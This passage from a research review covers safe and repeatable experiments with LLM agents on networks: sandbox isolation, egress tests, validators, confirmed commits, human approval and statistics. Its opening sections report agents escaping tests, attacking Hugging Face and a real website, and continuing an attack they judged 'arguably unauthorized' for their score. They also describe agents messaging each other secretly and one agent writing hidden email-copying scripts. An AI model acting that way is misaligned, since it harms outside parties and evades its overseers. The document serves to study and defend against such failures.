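The inquiry was too narrow to settle why the models behaved this way. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, focused on the period from 7 to 13 July, and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their scope excluded earlier incidents during training. OpenAI reports that similar cheating and secret messaging became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and believes that the messaging grew out of training agents to work in teams. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*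 reports that METR would test such an explanation by removing parts of the training data and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

### Later disclosures

In early August, OpenAI disclosed two more escapes from tests, according to *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026). In one, an agent broke into a real website. After an initial scan of its own evaluations, METR (2026) had no evidence that any agent had hacked a third party.

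Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes a different kind of event, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. After a reset of its context (the text that the model has in view), an agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that this was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions. Network operators rarely publish near misses like this.

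### Which remedy fits which cause

In Anthropic's test, an experimenter's configuration error left the internet connection open. A more cautious model would have done less damage, but the connection would still have been open. The direct remedy is to check every possible path to the internet before a run and to monitor traffic during it.

An agent that mistakes real systems for part of a test needs accurate information. Anthropic's prompt made this mistake worse by telling Claude that there was no internet access, which Claude could use to explain away evidence that there was. Anthropic thinks a clear list of permitted and forbidden systems would probably have kept Claude off the internet. That is plausible for Mythos 5, which objected to the attack as long as it treated the internet as real.

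Giving an agent more information helps much less when it already knows a target is out of bounds and continues for the sake of its score. One OpenAI agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but went ahead. Others on the same board refused to join in, so the agents' circumstances alone didn't determine what they did. OpenAI is changing its training to reward agents that report a broken task or stop safely. Testers can also remove impossible tasks or give agents an acceptable way to give up. OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product.

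Several cases combine these causes. Opus 4.7, for example, had a false description of its surroundings, but it also continued after its reasoning had corrected the mistake. The agents' beliefs are also uncertain, because the evidence for them comes mostly from their written reasoning.

A controlled experiment could help show whether agents attack outside systems because they wrongly believe the systems are fake or because they are pursuing a score. A researcher could build a sealed range with imitation outside systems, then vary whether the prompt calls these systems real and whether the task has a permitted solution. False belief would be the likelier cause if calling the systems real stopped most attacks, and pursuit of a score would be likelier if attacks stopped only when the task had a permitted solution. The result would need careful interpretation because the agent might still suspect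 that everything was staged.

### Why 10 of 122 is not a failure rate

Ten of the 122 runs (8.2 per cent) reached outside systems, but the rate varied widely between models. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, and the other five models in none of their combined 44. Those five averaged only about nine runs each, which is too few to show that they are safe.

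The runs also influenced each other. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's single sustained effort. The ten affected runs are therefore much weaker evidence than ten independent events.

Anthropic's first review gives a very different figure, 6 runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That isn't the true rate either, because it covers many kinds of test and the review missed some transcripts. The two figures mainly show how much the rate depends on which runs a researcher counts.

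Neither figure describes ordinary network operations. These agents were told to attack, ran without the usual filters and often faced tasks they couldn't solve. An agent repairing the office's route to its file server has a legitimate target and usually a permitted solution. Its risk could be far lower, but could also be higher in one respect, because an operations agent may already hold the passwords and permissions that the test agents had to steal. Measuring that risk would require many runs of ordinary network tasks, including some with no permitted solution.

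The incidents are relevant to emulator experiments in general, because even an emulated network with no attack task can have a connection for installing software, or storage that several runs share. OpenAI's agents used one such service both to get out of the test environment and to pool their work. Even if they had never reached Hugging Face, the pooling would have spoiled the measurement, because an agent's score doesn't show what it can do alone if hundreds of others helped it.

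## Limiting the damage an agent can do during an experiment

Experimenters can't rely on an agent's caution to prevent damage, because that caution is often what they are measuring. They need safeguards outside the agent, and they need several because no single one stops every failure. The first is a limit on what the agent can affect, set before it proposes anything.

### Isolation

Suppose the four-router network runs in an emulator on one computer. The agent needs to reach only the virtual routers, but its software also exchanges text with the model, which usually runs on a provider's computers across the internet. The experimenters need their own access too. These three kinds of traffic should use separate networks.

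The model service causes the most difficulty because it seems to require an internet connection. A safe design splits the agent's software in two. A controlling program outside the test environment calls the model and passes the text of its command to a machine inside. That machine has no route to the internet, so the commands it runs can't reach systems outside the experiment.

If the test environment needs an outside service, a firewall should block all outgoing traffic except to listed destinations. Blocking only known dangers fails as soon as somebody forgets one. Even a listed service can become a way out, as OpenAI's package service did in 2026, so it is safer to copy all the software in before the run and delete any shared storage afterwards. The firewall should also cover DNS, because an agent can hide data in the names it looks up.

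The environment should contain no real passwords or keys. If an agent gets out with an invented password, it can't use the password to access anything, and an attempt to use it elsewhere can trigger an alarm.

Experimenters must be able to keep their own access whatever the agent does. *PEERING* (Schlinker, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) describes an internet routing testbed whose servers give the routing software its own network ports and tables, separate from the host computer's. If a faulty configuration breaks the routing software's connections, staff can still log in and reset them.

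Isolation protects outsiders whether the agent is careless, mistaken about its surroundings or determined to raise its score, but it doesn't protect the test network. It is of limited use on a live network because the people at risk are inside the isolated area.

### Testing the boundary before the run

Experimenters should try to cross the boundary themselves before running the agent. They need to test from the agent's machine and with its permissions, because an administrator's traffic may take a different path. They also need to send the test traffic to their own server on the internet, so they can check whether it arrived. A missing reply doesn't prove that nothing got out, since a packet may have left and only the reply may have been blocked.

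| Attempt from the agent's machine | Required result |
|---|---|
| Contact the outside server by name and by numerical address | No packet reaches the server |
| Repeat this with IPv6, the newer system of addresses | No packet reaches the server |
| Look up a domain name that the experimenters own | No query reaches that domain's name server |
| Read files or messages from another run | Refused |
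| Log in to the computer that hosts the emulator | Refused |
| Read the port status on router B | Works |

The last attempt matters because a machine with no working connections would pass the others. The experimenters should repeat the whole test after every change to the environment.

One such attempt would probably have exposed the open connection in Anthropic's tests, but it would not have revealed the unknown software flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited. To guard against such flaws, a separate program has to watch outgoing traffic throughout the run and stop the run if anything unexpected appears.

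### Limits on what the agent may choose

The strictest limit is to give the agent only read-only tools. An agent that can only read counters and tables can't shut a port, although it can still give bad advice, reveal private data or slow a router with thousands of requests. The device has to enforce the limit through the permissions on the agent's account, because an agent can ignore an instruction in its prompt.

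With pre-approved templates, people write and test the commands in advance, and the agent fills in the values. Hashemi Natanzi, Gajjar and colleagues (2026), in *Advanced AI Service Provisioning in O-RAN through LLM Engine Integration*, use this method on a 5G testbed with a simulated radio link. An LLM interprets the operator's goal, and software puts the resulting values into a tested template for a small control program. They report that this kept control logic invented by the LLM from reaching the network.

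The LLM can still enter the wrong values. If an operator wants to reserve 20 per cent of a cell's capacity for users at its edge and the LLM enters 80, the program will run as tested but leave too little for everyone else. Hashemi Natanzi and colleagues found that the LLM sometimes misread vague requests such as "protect cell-edge users", where the operator hasn't said what to protect them from. They also warn that two programs can conflict, for example if one is meant to raise data rates and the other to save energy with the same radio capacity.

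A finite list of options lets experimenters check every choice beforehand. But a series of acceptable choices can still do harm, as the oscillating rate limits on FABRIC did, so the limits also have to cover the pace of change. He, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI-RAN*, propose a gate for radio networks that allows a change only if

r ≤ α, u ≤ β, b ≤ B, c ≥ τ, δ ≤ S and ρ ≤ R

Here r is the predicted risk of breaking a service guarantee, u is the uncertainty, b is the use of computing and signalling resources, and c is a score for the consistency of the explanation. The scope δ is the number of cells or groups of radio blocks affected, and ρ is the recent rate of changes. The symbols on the right are limits. If any condition fails, the controller takes a smaller step, waits or returns to an approved configuration. It also can't reverse a change until a set period has passed, unless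 a serious safety limit requires it.

The limits on scope and rate are the most dependable, because software can count cells and changes, whereas a predicted risk may be wrong. He and colleagues removed the gate in a simulation of 12 radio cells. This increased energy use, signalling and the number of actions more than removing any other component did, because large changes had side effects that later changes had to correct. The paper plots only rescaled scores, so the size of the benefit is unclear. The fast controllers behind the gate also worked without an LLM, so the result supports slowing down automatic changes in general but is only weak evidence about LLM agents.

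*A Framework for LLM Agent-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop* (Cui, Xing and Zhang, 2025), a draft that expired in April 2026, recommends an order for checking a configuration that an agent proposes. A validator first compares the proposal with a formal description of the device's settings and their permitted values. Access rules then determine whether this agent may create, change or delete the setting, and a person reviews the proposal only after both checks. The access rules are necessary because a command that shuts down a critical router can still be valid.

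*NETCONF Protocol* (Enns, 2011) defines a standard protocol for configuring network devices, with an option that makes a device test a proposed configuration without applying it.

A formal check goes further and computes what the configuration would do in every situation of a given kind. Suppose an agent proposes to shut A's port towards C in the healthy four-router network. A simple test accepts the change because the office can still reach the file server through B. A formal check could also require the connection to survive the failure of any single link. The original configuration meets this requirement because the routes through B and C share no link. With the port shut, a failure of either A–B or B–D would cut the office off, so the formal check rejects the change.

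This check would still miss an overloaded link, or a loop during convergence, unless its model includes them. It also covers only requirements that somebody has written down. Engineers often know of others, which is one reason to involve a person.

### Human approval

A reviewer can catch a mistake that the rules don't cover, such as restarting a router while the office is running its payroll. But reviewing an experiment of 200 runs with ten changes each takes about 67 hours, at two minutes per change. The network also changes while a request waits, so an approval should expire after a short time, and the validator should check the command again just before it runs.

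People also become less attentive when automation is usually right. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a research review, found that experts as well as beginners monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't solve the problem. The research predates LLM agents, but someone who approves an agent's commands is in much the same position, because most proposals are sound and the reviewer usually has other work to do.

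Cui, Xing and Zhang want each proposal to include a confidence score, for instance from 0 to 100, to help the reviewer. This could make reviewers less attentive, since a busy reviewer who sees a score of 95 may skip the check, even though the score comes from the same system as the proposal. They also suggest showing what would probably happen if nobody acted, which seems more useful. Finally, they require a record of the time, the agent, the reviewer's decision and the command that finally ran, so researchers can study the refusals later.

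Experimenters can measure how well approval works by mixing known harmful proposals with the real ones, while software prevents the planted commands from running. If a reviewer refuses 12 of 20 planted proposals, approval stops roughly 60 per cent of mistakes of that kind.

### A change that lapses unless somebody confirms it

NETCONF (RFC 6241) also has an optional feature called a confirmed commit. A commit makes a proposed configuration active. After a confirmed commit, the device restores the previous configuration unless it receives a confirmation within a set time, which is 600 seconds by default. Hansford (2013) points out in *RFC Errata* that the name is misleading, because the commit still has to be confirmed.

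This helps when an agent cuts its own management link. Suppose the link between B and D has failed, and an agent beside A manages D through C. The agent means to shut D's port towards B but names the port towards C:

1. The agent sends D a confirmed commit with a limit of 120 seconds.
2. D shuts the port towards C, and both D and the file server become unreachable.
3. The agent can no longer contact D, so it can't correct the mistake or confirm the change.
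4. D restores the old configuration when it detects that the agent's session has ended, or after 120 seconds at the latest.
5. The port reopens, the routers converge, and the agent can log in again.

An ordinary commit would have left D cut off. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* recommends using a confirmed commit to check that a change doesn't block management access.

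The office still loses access to its server for up to two minutes, or ten with the default limit, plus the time for convergence. But too short a limit can undo a good change. If the agent waits 30 seconds for convergence and then needs two turns of 30 seconds each to check the result, it needs 90 seconds in total, so a limit of 60 seconds would undo the change before the agent finished checking it.

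An agent can also defeat the protection without intending to. According to Juniper, it can postpone the rollback indefinitely by sending further confirmed commits. An option called "persist" keeps the change in place when the session ends, leaving only the timer to undo it. The text of the standard that Hansford reproduces also lets the final confirmation introduce additional changes, which would take effect with no timer. The validator should refuse all three unless the experimenters have approved them.

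It is also better if the agent doesn't confirm its own changes. An agent that has misdiagnosed a fault may confirm a harmful change, since its confirmation shows only that it can still reach the device. A separate program could test the connections that matter, including those of other users, and confirm the change only if they all work.

Each device has its own timer, so a change to several routers needs further coordination. If B keeps a new link cost and D goes back to the old one, the network is left in a state that nobody planned. PEERING's software applies either all of a change to a server or none of it, but this is harder to guarantee across a whole network.

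A rollback restores settings, but it can't recover lost packets, dropped emergency calls, deleted customer files or private data that has left the network. It also can't repair a receiver damaged by too much optical power.

Other networks may also have reacted already. In 2010, RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe and neighbouring regions, ran an experiment with Duke University. They announced a route with an attribute (a piece of extra information) that complied with the BGP standard but was new to the internet. Romijn explains that some Cisco routers corrupted the announcement before passing it on, which caused neighbouring routers to drop their connections to them. The experimenters withdrew the announcement on schedule and only then discovered that it had disrupted other networks for about 30 minutes.

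### Staged exposure

Experimenters can limit the damage by gradually increasing how much of the network an agent can affect. They begin with replay, in which the agent receives recorded data from past incidents. The agent can't cause harm during replay, but the data doesn't change in response to its actions.

Next, the agent can read live measurements and make recommendations that nobody carries out. Engineers work as usual and make their decisions before they see the agent's recommendations, so that the two can be compared fairly. This stage shows whether the agent raises false alarms when the measurements contain real noise. To learn what its commands do, the experimenters then need to let it control a small part of the network, perhaps one pair of routers with an alternative route around them. If that goes well, they can add more.

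A trial must include many harmless changes before it can show that an agent rarely causes harm. If each change independently has a probability p of causing harm, the probability that n changes are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. A hundred harmless changes therefore rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only harm rates above about 3 per cent. At 3 per cent, an agent that makes 20 changes a day would still cause harm roughly every other day. The trial should also include the busiest hours, because the defect behind Microsoft's outage did not appear until traffic peaked.

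Experimenters should write down the stop conditions before each stage, when nobody yet has a reason to excuse a warning. On the four-router network, the run could end if the office loses its connection to the server for more than five seconds, a packet heads for an unlisted address, two changes lapse within an hour, or the monitoring fails. A separate program should enforce these rules. The plan must also specify whether stopping means freezing the network, finishing the current change or undoing it, because freezing the network halfway through a change can be worse than either alternative.

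### PEERING and real internet routes

The best precedent for safe experiments on live infrastructure is the PEERING testbed. It lets researchers announce real routes to the internet through BGP, where a bad announcement can divert or cut off other people's traffic. Schlinker and colleagues justify this risk by arguing that simulations are limited by what researchers know about the internet's layout and the policies of its networks. By 2019, PEERING had 13 sites and had supported more than 40 experiments.

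Researchers never control the routers that face the internet. An enforcement program receives the researchers' announcements first and passes on only those that comply with the rules. An experiment can announce only its own addresses and can't send packets that appear to come from anyone else's. It can make up to 144 updates a day for each block of addresses at each site, an average of one every ten minutes. If the enforcement program becomes overloaded, it blocks all experimental announcements, which also interrupts legitimate research.

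PEERING gives researchers narrow permissions at first, and they must request anything unusual. Staff review each proposal, and the review also tells them whom to contact if another network complains. By 2019 they had rejected two proposals as too risky, including one that involved routes listing thousands of networks. People approve the plan once and software checks every announcement, which avoids much of the effort of human approval. The same division of work would suit agents, since nobody can carefully review hundreds of commands a day.

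Schlinker and colleagues test their filters on an emulated copy of the system, with the same software and configuration, instead of attacking the live one. They run two experiments on the copy, one that needs a certain permission and one that doesn't. Each runs with and without the permission, and software checks which routes get out. They try configuration changes on a few of the real servers before changing the rest. Researchers must also debug their code in a controlled environment before they use the PEERING testbed.

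These measures don't make an experiment completely safe. Schlinker and colleagues accept that they can't prove safety, because even a correct announcement can trigger a bug in somebody else's router. Cunha's *BGP Experiment* (2019), a thread on the North American network operators' mailing list, records such a case. The researchers gave almost three weeks' notice, limited each announcement to 15 minutes and promised to stop if problems arose. According to Cunha, they had tested the announcement on three kinds of router software without trouble. But they had not tested it on FRR, and on 7 January routers running FRR reset their connections.

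The researchers halted the experiment, and Cunha reported the next day that FRR's developers had produced a fix. When the announcements resumed on 23 January, an operator complained that networks in Asia and Australia had been affected again. The researchers permanently cancelled the experiment that day.

Many operators thought this was the wrong decision. Job, who took part in the thread, argued that the faulty software was the real problem and that attackers wouldn't stop if asked politely by email. Randy doubted that a single announcement could have caused the disruption described. Both arguments have some merit, since the experiment exposed a bug that the software's developers then fixed, but the people whose connections failed hadn't agreed to help find it.

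PEERING is a precedent for the safeguards, but it provides no evidence about LLM agents. Its filters would apply equally to an agent's announcements. However, PEERING carries only experimental traffic, and an agent in charge of an operator's ordinary traffic could do much more damage without breaking any of PEERING's rules.

### People who never consented

The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, sets out four principles that adapt the ethics of research on human subjects to computers and networks.

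Respect for persons normally requires informed consent, and it also covers people the research affects but doesn't study. An operator's permission to test an agent doesn't count as consent from everyone whose packets cross the network. Experimenters could ask the staff of one office to volunteer, then confine the agent to the volunteers' traffic. If they can't ask everyone affected, they need an independent review and much lower risk.

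Beneficence means that researchers should identify the possible harms and benefits, then reduce the harms as far as they can. If researchers can answer the question with an emulator, using live traffic is hard to justify. Justice concerns who bears the burden. An operator shouldn't test an agent on its poorest customers just because they are the least likely to complain. The fourth principle, respect for law and the public interest, includes being open about methods and accountable for the results.

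The 2019 experiment shows how difficult it can be to notify everyone an experiment affects. The researchers announced their plans on a North American mailing list, but the operator who complained said others in Asia and Australia "had no idea what was happening or why". An experiment should therefore also have a contact address that outsiders can find and somebody available to stop the run.

### How much freedom the agent should have

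Tight limits protect the network, but they may hide how the agent would behave without them. Hashemi Natanzi et al. repeated their test with four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and all four produced identical control programs. They treat this as a sign that their design works with any model. The identical output also means that the test couldn't reveal differences in the models' judgement, because the template left so little to decide. He et al. acknowledge that constraints can also rule out useful actions.

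Researchers who favour giving agents more freedom can argue that it is better to discover dangerous behaviour in an experiment than after an operator relaxes the rules. If a validator refuses every harmful command and the experiment reports only the network's final state, a reckless agent and a careful one can get the same safety score.

Tight limits also make scientific sense. An operator would deploy the agent with a validator and restricted permissions, so a test of the whole system should include them. Tests of an unrestricted agent may not predict how a restricted one behaves, because an agent can change its plan when an action is refused. On a live network, observing an unrestricted agent doesn't justify exposing people to an outage.

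The sensible compromise is to give the agent much more freedom in emulation than on real equipment. In a sealed emulator, the agent can use almost any command, including ones that destroy the network, because the experimenters can rebuild it. They can also run the same tasks with and without each limit to find out how much of the safety comes from the agent rather than from the limits. On real equipment, the agent can take only a short list of actions, and the software records refused proposals as a sign of what the agent would otherwise have done.

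If an agent is restricted on the real network and runs freely only in an emulator, nobody observes how it behaves without restrictions under real conditions. It may also behave differently if it suspects that the network is emulated. Experimenters can reduce these problems by making the emulator more realistic and by relaxing the limits on real equipment that carries no users' traffic. The emulator has to stay isolated throughout, because an agent with wide freedom inside it has the most opportunities to find a way out.

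## Making results repeatable

A safe experiment may not be repeatable. An agent may repair a network on one attempt and fail on the next, even if the experimenters change nothing. To compare two agents, they need to know how much of the difference in their results could come from this variation. Other researchers also need enough information to check the work.

### Runs, results and conclusions

Repeating a run means giving the same agent the same task again and getting the same actions. Reproducing a result means getting about the same score, such as 62 per cent of faults repaired in one laboratory and 60 in another. Confirming a conclusion means finding, for example, that agent X still repairs more faults than agent Y, even if both do worse on the second laboratory's equipment.

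Thareja and colleagues separate results from conclusions in their FABRIC study. They also cite the Association for Computing Machinery's definitions: the same team with the same setup tests repeatability, a different team with the same setup tests reproducibility, and a different team with a different setup tests replicability. An operator choosing an agent mostly needs the conclusion to hold, because its network will differ from the test network. An engineer who wants to know why an agent shut a port needs to repeat the run.

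Two runs can also agree in one respect and differ in another. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separately measures whether an agent reaches the same outcome, takes a similar path and uses similar resources across runs. For example, two runs can both repair the four-router network even though only one cuts off the office during the repair.

### Where the variation comes from

In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) classify variation between an agent's runs by the layer where it enters, from the model's choice of words to its tools' responses. They point out that a random seed, the number that fixes a program's random draws, can't keep a database unchanged or prevent a timeout. Network experiments have additional sources of variation.

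| Source | What can differ between two runs | What the researcher can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model sampling | The model draws a different word from its list of likely ones | Fix the seed and settings, if the service allows it |
| Silent model updates | The provider changes the model but keeps its name | Use a dated version or a local copy |
| Numerical differences in serving | Rounding changes which word ranks first | Control how the server groups and stores requests |
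| Protocol timing | Routes arrive in a different order | Record when each router settles |
| Emulator load | A busy computer delays the virtual routers | Run one network at a time |
| Shared hardware | Other users' experiments affect delays and data rates | Repeat the runs at different times |

If agent X runs in the morning and agent Y in the afternoon, a change in the testbed or the model service can look like a difference between the agents. Alternating their runs makes this less likely.

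A small difference early in a run can grow because each action determines what the agent observes next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) examined 60,000 runs by agents that repair software. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of tokens (the pieces of text a model produces one at a time) and then led to different solutions.

### Why temperature 0 is not enough

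Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses among likely tokens. At temperature 0 it always takes the token with the highest score, but the same input can still give different outputs because the scores can change slightly from run to run.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A model does an enormous number of these additions for each token. If two commands have nearly equal scores, rounding can determine whether the agent reads a port's status or restarts the port.

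On a commercial service, the order of additions can depend on other customers' requests. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the hardware groups the additions. In a September 2025 analysis quoted by Willison, Thinking Machines Lab says nearly all such services give varying answers mainly because the load, and therefore the batch size, changes. A fixed seed doesn't help because it controls only the random draws.

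Servers can use calculations that give the same result for every batch size, but these are slower. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which a server with 11 simultaneous requests produced 931 tokens a second. When one request required repeatable output, the whole batch had to use the slower method and the rate fell to about 415. *CoRun* (2026) reports losses of up to 74 per cent with this kind of method and proposes filling every batch to a fixed size instead. Providers have little commercial reason to accept such losses for a few researchers.

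Reusing stored calculations can also make repeated runs differ. An agent sends its whole history to the model at every turn, and the server saves time by reusing its work on the part it has already processed. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates the effect with 80 tool-use tasks run at temperature 0, with a fixed seed and one request at a time. Without reuse, two runs produced identical tokens in all ten combinations of model and server software. With reuse, between 8.8 and 77.5 per cent of tasks took a different course on the second run.

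Most of this variation came from data the server kept from earlier tasks. In one combination, 31 of the 80 tasks differed between runs with a second, server-wide store on, which is the default, and only one differed with it off. An agent's result can therefore depend on which tasks came before. Researchers who run their own model can restart the server before each pass and publish the task order. The experiment used open models on consumer graphics cards, so its percentages don't apply to large commercial services.

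Silent model updates are harder to rule out. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes earlier work that compares outputs to detect when a provider has switched to a cheaper or less precise version of a model. Experimenters could send the same test prompts before and after their runs. A few mismatches wouldn't prove that the model had changed, since rounding also alters answers, but a large shift would be reason to discard the comparison.

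Perfect repeatability isn't always desirable. If every source of variation is fixed, 100 runs of a task will be identical. That is useful for finding a bug, but an operator's server will have a different load and history. To estimate how an agent will perform there, researchers should let these conditions vary and report the spread of results.

### How many tasks are enough

Suppose an agent succeeds on 40 per cent of the tasks in a test. If the tasks are independent, the margin of error at the usual 95 per cent level is

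Margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N)

where p is the success rate and N the number of tasks. Zhou and colleagues use this formula for NetArena.

| Tasks | Margin | Plausible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 points | 26 to 54% |
| 1,000 | 3.0 points | 37 to 43% |
| 4,000 | 1.5 points | 38.5 to 41.5% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks, which is a lot of work when experts write each one by hand. NetArena generates its tasks with software, so Zhou and colleagues could compare small and large tests of the same agents. With 100 to 150 tasks per application, the confidence intervals of some agents overlapped by as much as 85 per cent. With thousands of tasks, the overlap fell to 0. In data-centre planning, for instance, GPT-4o with the ReAct method was hard to distinguish from two Qwen agents on 100 tasks but clearly ahead of them on 5,000.

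But overlap is only a rough guide. Suppose two agents score 40 and 52 per cent on separate sets of 150 tasks. Their intervals overlap between about 44 and 48 per cent, but the difference of 12 points has a margin of error of 11.2 points, so it is probably real. It is better to calculate the interval for the difference. If both agents attempt the same tasks, researchers can also count the tasks that only one of them solves, which removes much of the variation caused by task difficulty.

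A larger set doesn't correct a bad mix of tasks. Average correctness in NetArena was 38 per cent on the small sets and 24 per cent on the large ones. With about 400 tasks in the small sets, chance is unlikely to explain the 14-point gap, so those sets may also have been easier. The narrow interval from a large set also applies only to the kinds of problem that the software can generate.

### Many runs of few templates

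Suppose a researcher writes ten templates and makes 100 versions of each by changing the addresses. If an agent solves either every version of a template or none, the 1,000 runs give only ten independent results. At a 40 per cent success rate, the margin of error is then about 30 percentage points, rather than the 3 points expected from 1,000 independent runs.

Most cases lie between these extremes. If each task or template has m runs, and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between tasks, the runs are worth about

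Effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives a ρ of 0.78 for an agent built on a Sonnet model, which attempted 87 tasks five times each. Those 435 runs contain about as much information on its average success as 106 independent ones. Researchers with few templates should therefore calculate the margin from the average score of each template. Writing new templates usually helps more than adding versions of old ones.

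Repeated runs are necessary to find out whether an agent is dependable. If runs are independent, an agent that succeeds on a task 80 per cent of the time has a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) of succeeding five times in a row. But an average of 80 per cent across a benchmark could also come from an agent that always solves four-fifths of the tasks and never solves the rest, which would succeed five times in a row on 80 per cent of the tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes these cases using pass^k, the probability that k runs of a task all succeed, averaged over the tasks.

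The Sonnet agent succeeded in 19.3 per cent of single runs and passed all five runs on 13.8 per cent of tasks. If all tasks were equally hard, the expected rate of passing all five runs would be only 0.03 per cent (0.193 to the fifth power). The agent still wasn't fully consistent, since it solved 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time.

A steady average score can hide individual results that change from run to run. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding agent's overall score barely changed across five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, yet 16 of the 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others. In FaulT-Bench, Tseng and colleagues found that scores for 8 per cent of agent and scenario pairs differed by at least half the scale between runs. A single run is therefore poor evidence of how an agent performs on a single scenario.

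Confirming a small improvement also takes repeated runs. On 500 software tasks, the scores in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run the researchers picked, and setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the variation. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis of what appears to be the same experiment, which estimated that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36.

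### Rare failures

If an agent causes no outage in ten runs, the formula for the margin gives 0 ± 0, which is plainly wrong. As in a trial on a live network, the upper limit on the failure rate p comes from the probability of a clean record:

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.26

If an agent completes ten independent runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering this limit to 1 per cent takes 299 runs without a failure. An average FaulT-Bench run takes six minutes, so testing one agent would take about 30 hours. The result would apply only to the kinds of task in the test, so 299 runs of one routing fault would not show how the agent handles a full queue.

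### Contamination and fresh tasks

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test tasks or their answers, so the model may succeed from memory. Zhou and colleagues consider contamination a high risk for fixed benchmarks, because the questions stay the same after publication. An agent with internet access could also look up the answers.

One remedy for contamination is to draw new tasks for every evaluation, with different networks, faults and addresses. To check whether a model has already trained on the published tasks, researchers could test an agent on those tasks and on new ones from the same generator. If the two sets were equally difficult, a score of 70 per cent on the published tasks and 50 per cent on the new ones would suggest that it had. Even with new tasks, a model can still learn the generator's patterns, as the small model that Zhou and colleagues trained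 on NetArena's planning tasks did.

Fresh tasks also make scores harder to compare. An agent with a true success rate of 40 per cent could easily score 11 points higher or lower on a second draw of 150 tasks than on the first. The fairest solution is to run old and new agents on the same fresh set. That may be impossible if a provider has withdrawn an older model. Including the same fixed tasks in both rounds then allows some comparison, as long as those tasks remain uncontaminated.

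Publishing trajectories makes the problem worse because they contain the answers. Researchers can publish a set in full after using it, along with its generator and seed, and draw the next set with a seed they keep private until the evaluation ends.

### Checks on the experiment itself

An experiment can also be wrong in the same way every time. If the software fails to inject a fault, the network stays healthy, and an agent that correctly reports no fault gets no credit. FaulT-Bench runs test commands on the affected devices after each injection to catch this. Tseng and colleagues also check the relevant behaviour of their healthy networks and document intended restrictions, such as blocked traffic between offices, so that nobody counts them as faults. They deploy a fresh network for every run and run one network at a time.

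Tseng and colleagues ran all three agents through the 200 main scenarios three times. One pass took about 59 hours and cost about 165 dollars. Many research groups can afford that, but the time and expense help to explain why some papers report only one run.

Experimenters also need to check the server that runs the model. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, the command for erasing the server's stored calculations reported success but erased nothing. The researchers noticed this from the server's count of reused tokens. If they had trusted the success message, their supposedly clean runs would have started with calculations left over from earlier ones.

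The do-nothing baseline and a script that applies a known repair can also be used to check the scoring. On fault tasks, the baseline should always fail and the script should always pass. If the baseline passes while the fault is still there, the scoring can't detect the fault.

### Rerunning published experiments on FABRIC

Even a careful experiment is hard for others to rerun if the paper leaves out steps. In June 2026, Thareja and colleagues tested whether an AI assistant could help by using Claude Opus 4.6 to rerun six studies on FABRIC: four of congestion control, one of molecular simulation and one of genetics. The assistant read each paper and wrote a plan, which a researcher corrected before the assistant wrote and ran the code. They then judged whether each original conclusion still held.

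| Original study | Conclusions | Main difference from the original |
|---|---|---|
| BBRv1 competing with CUBIC | Supported | Assistant rebuilt the experiment from the paper alone |
| BBRv2 over long distances | Partly supported | The rerun used a BBRv3 system in place of BBRv2 |
| BBRv1 with different buffers | Supported | Larger advantage in several settings |
| Models of how BBR shares a link | Partly supported | The team finished only the BBRv1 runs |
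| Molecular simulation | Three of five supported, one consistent, one untestable | Ordinary processors instead of graphics processors |
| Genetics | Six of eight supported, one partly, one not | Missing data |

The second row shows why version numbers matter. The files were labelled "bbr2", so a reader who saw only the files could have thought the rerun confirmed BBRv2's behaviour.

Thareja and colleagues attribute the one failed conclusion, a ranking of bacterial strains, to missing data for one strain. This explanation isn't obvious, because that strain isn't one of the two that swapped places at the top. The missing data could have affected the other strains' ranks through a step that processes all the strains together, but they report no test of this.

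People had to do much of the scientific work. The assistant ran some genetic analyses on too little data to give meaningful results and chose unsuitable statistical tests. When scripts had no written workflow, it couldn't work out what order to run them in, so a biologist supplied the order. It also couldn't judge whether a 15 per cent deviation came from different hardware or from a failed reproduction.

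Thareja and colleagues estimate that the assistant reduced the effort by a factor of 4 to 6, from about 155 hours to 28 across the three fields. They based the 155 hours on their memory of similar work rather than measuring it, and they accept that it may be too high. They also had help that most outsiders would lack, since one of them, Berent Aldikacti, led the original genetics study. The saving is plausible for installing software and adapting code, but its size is uncertain.

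None of the six original studies tested an LLM agent. Rerunning a study that did would be harder, because the model is part of the setup and its provider may have changed or withdrawn it.

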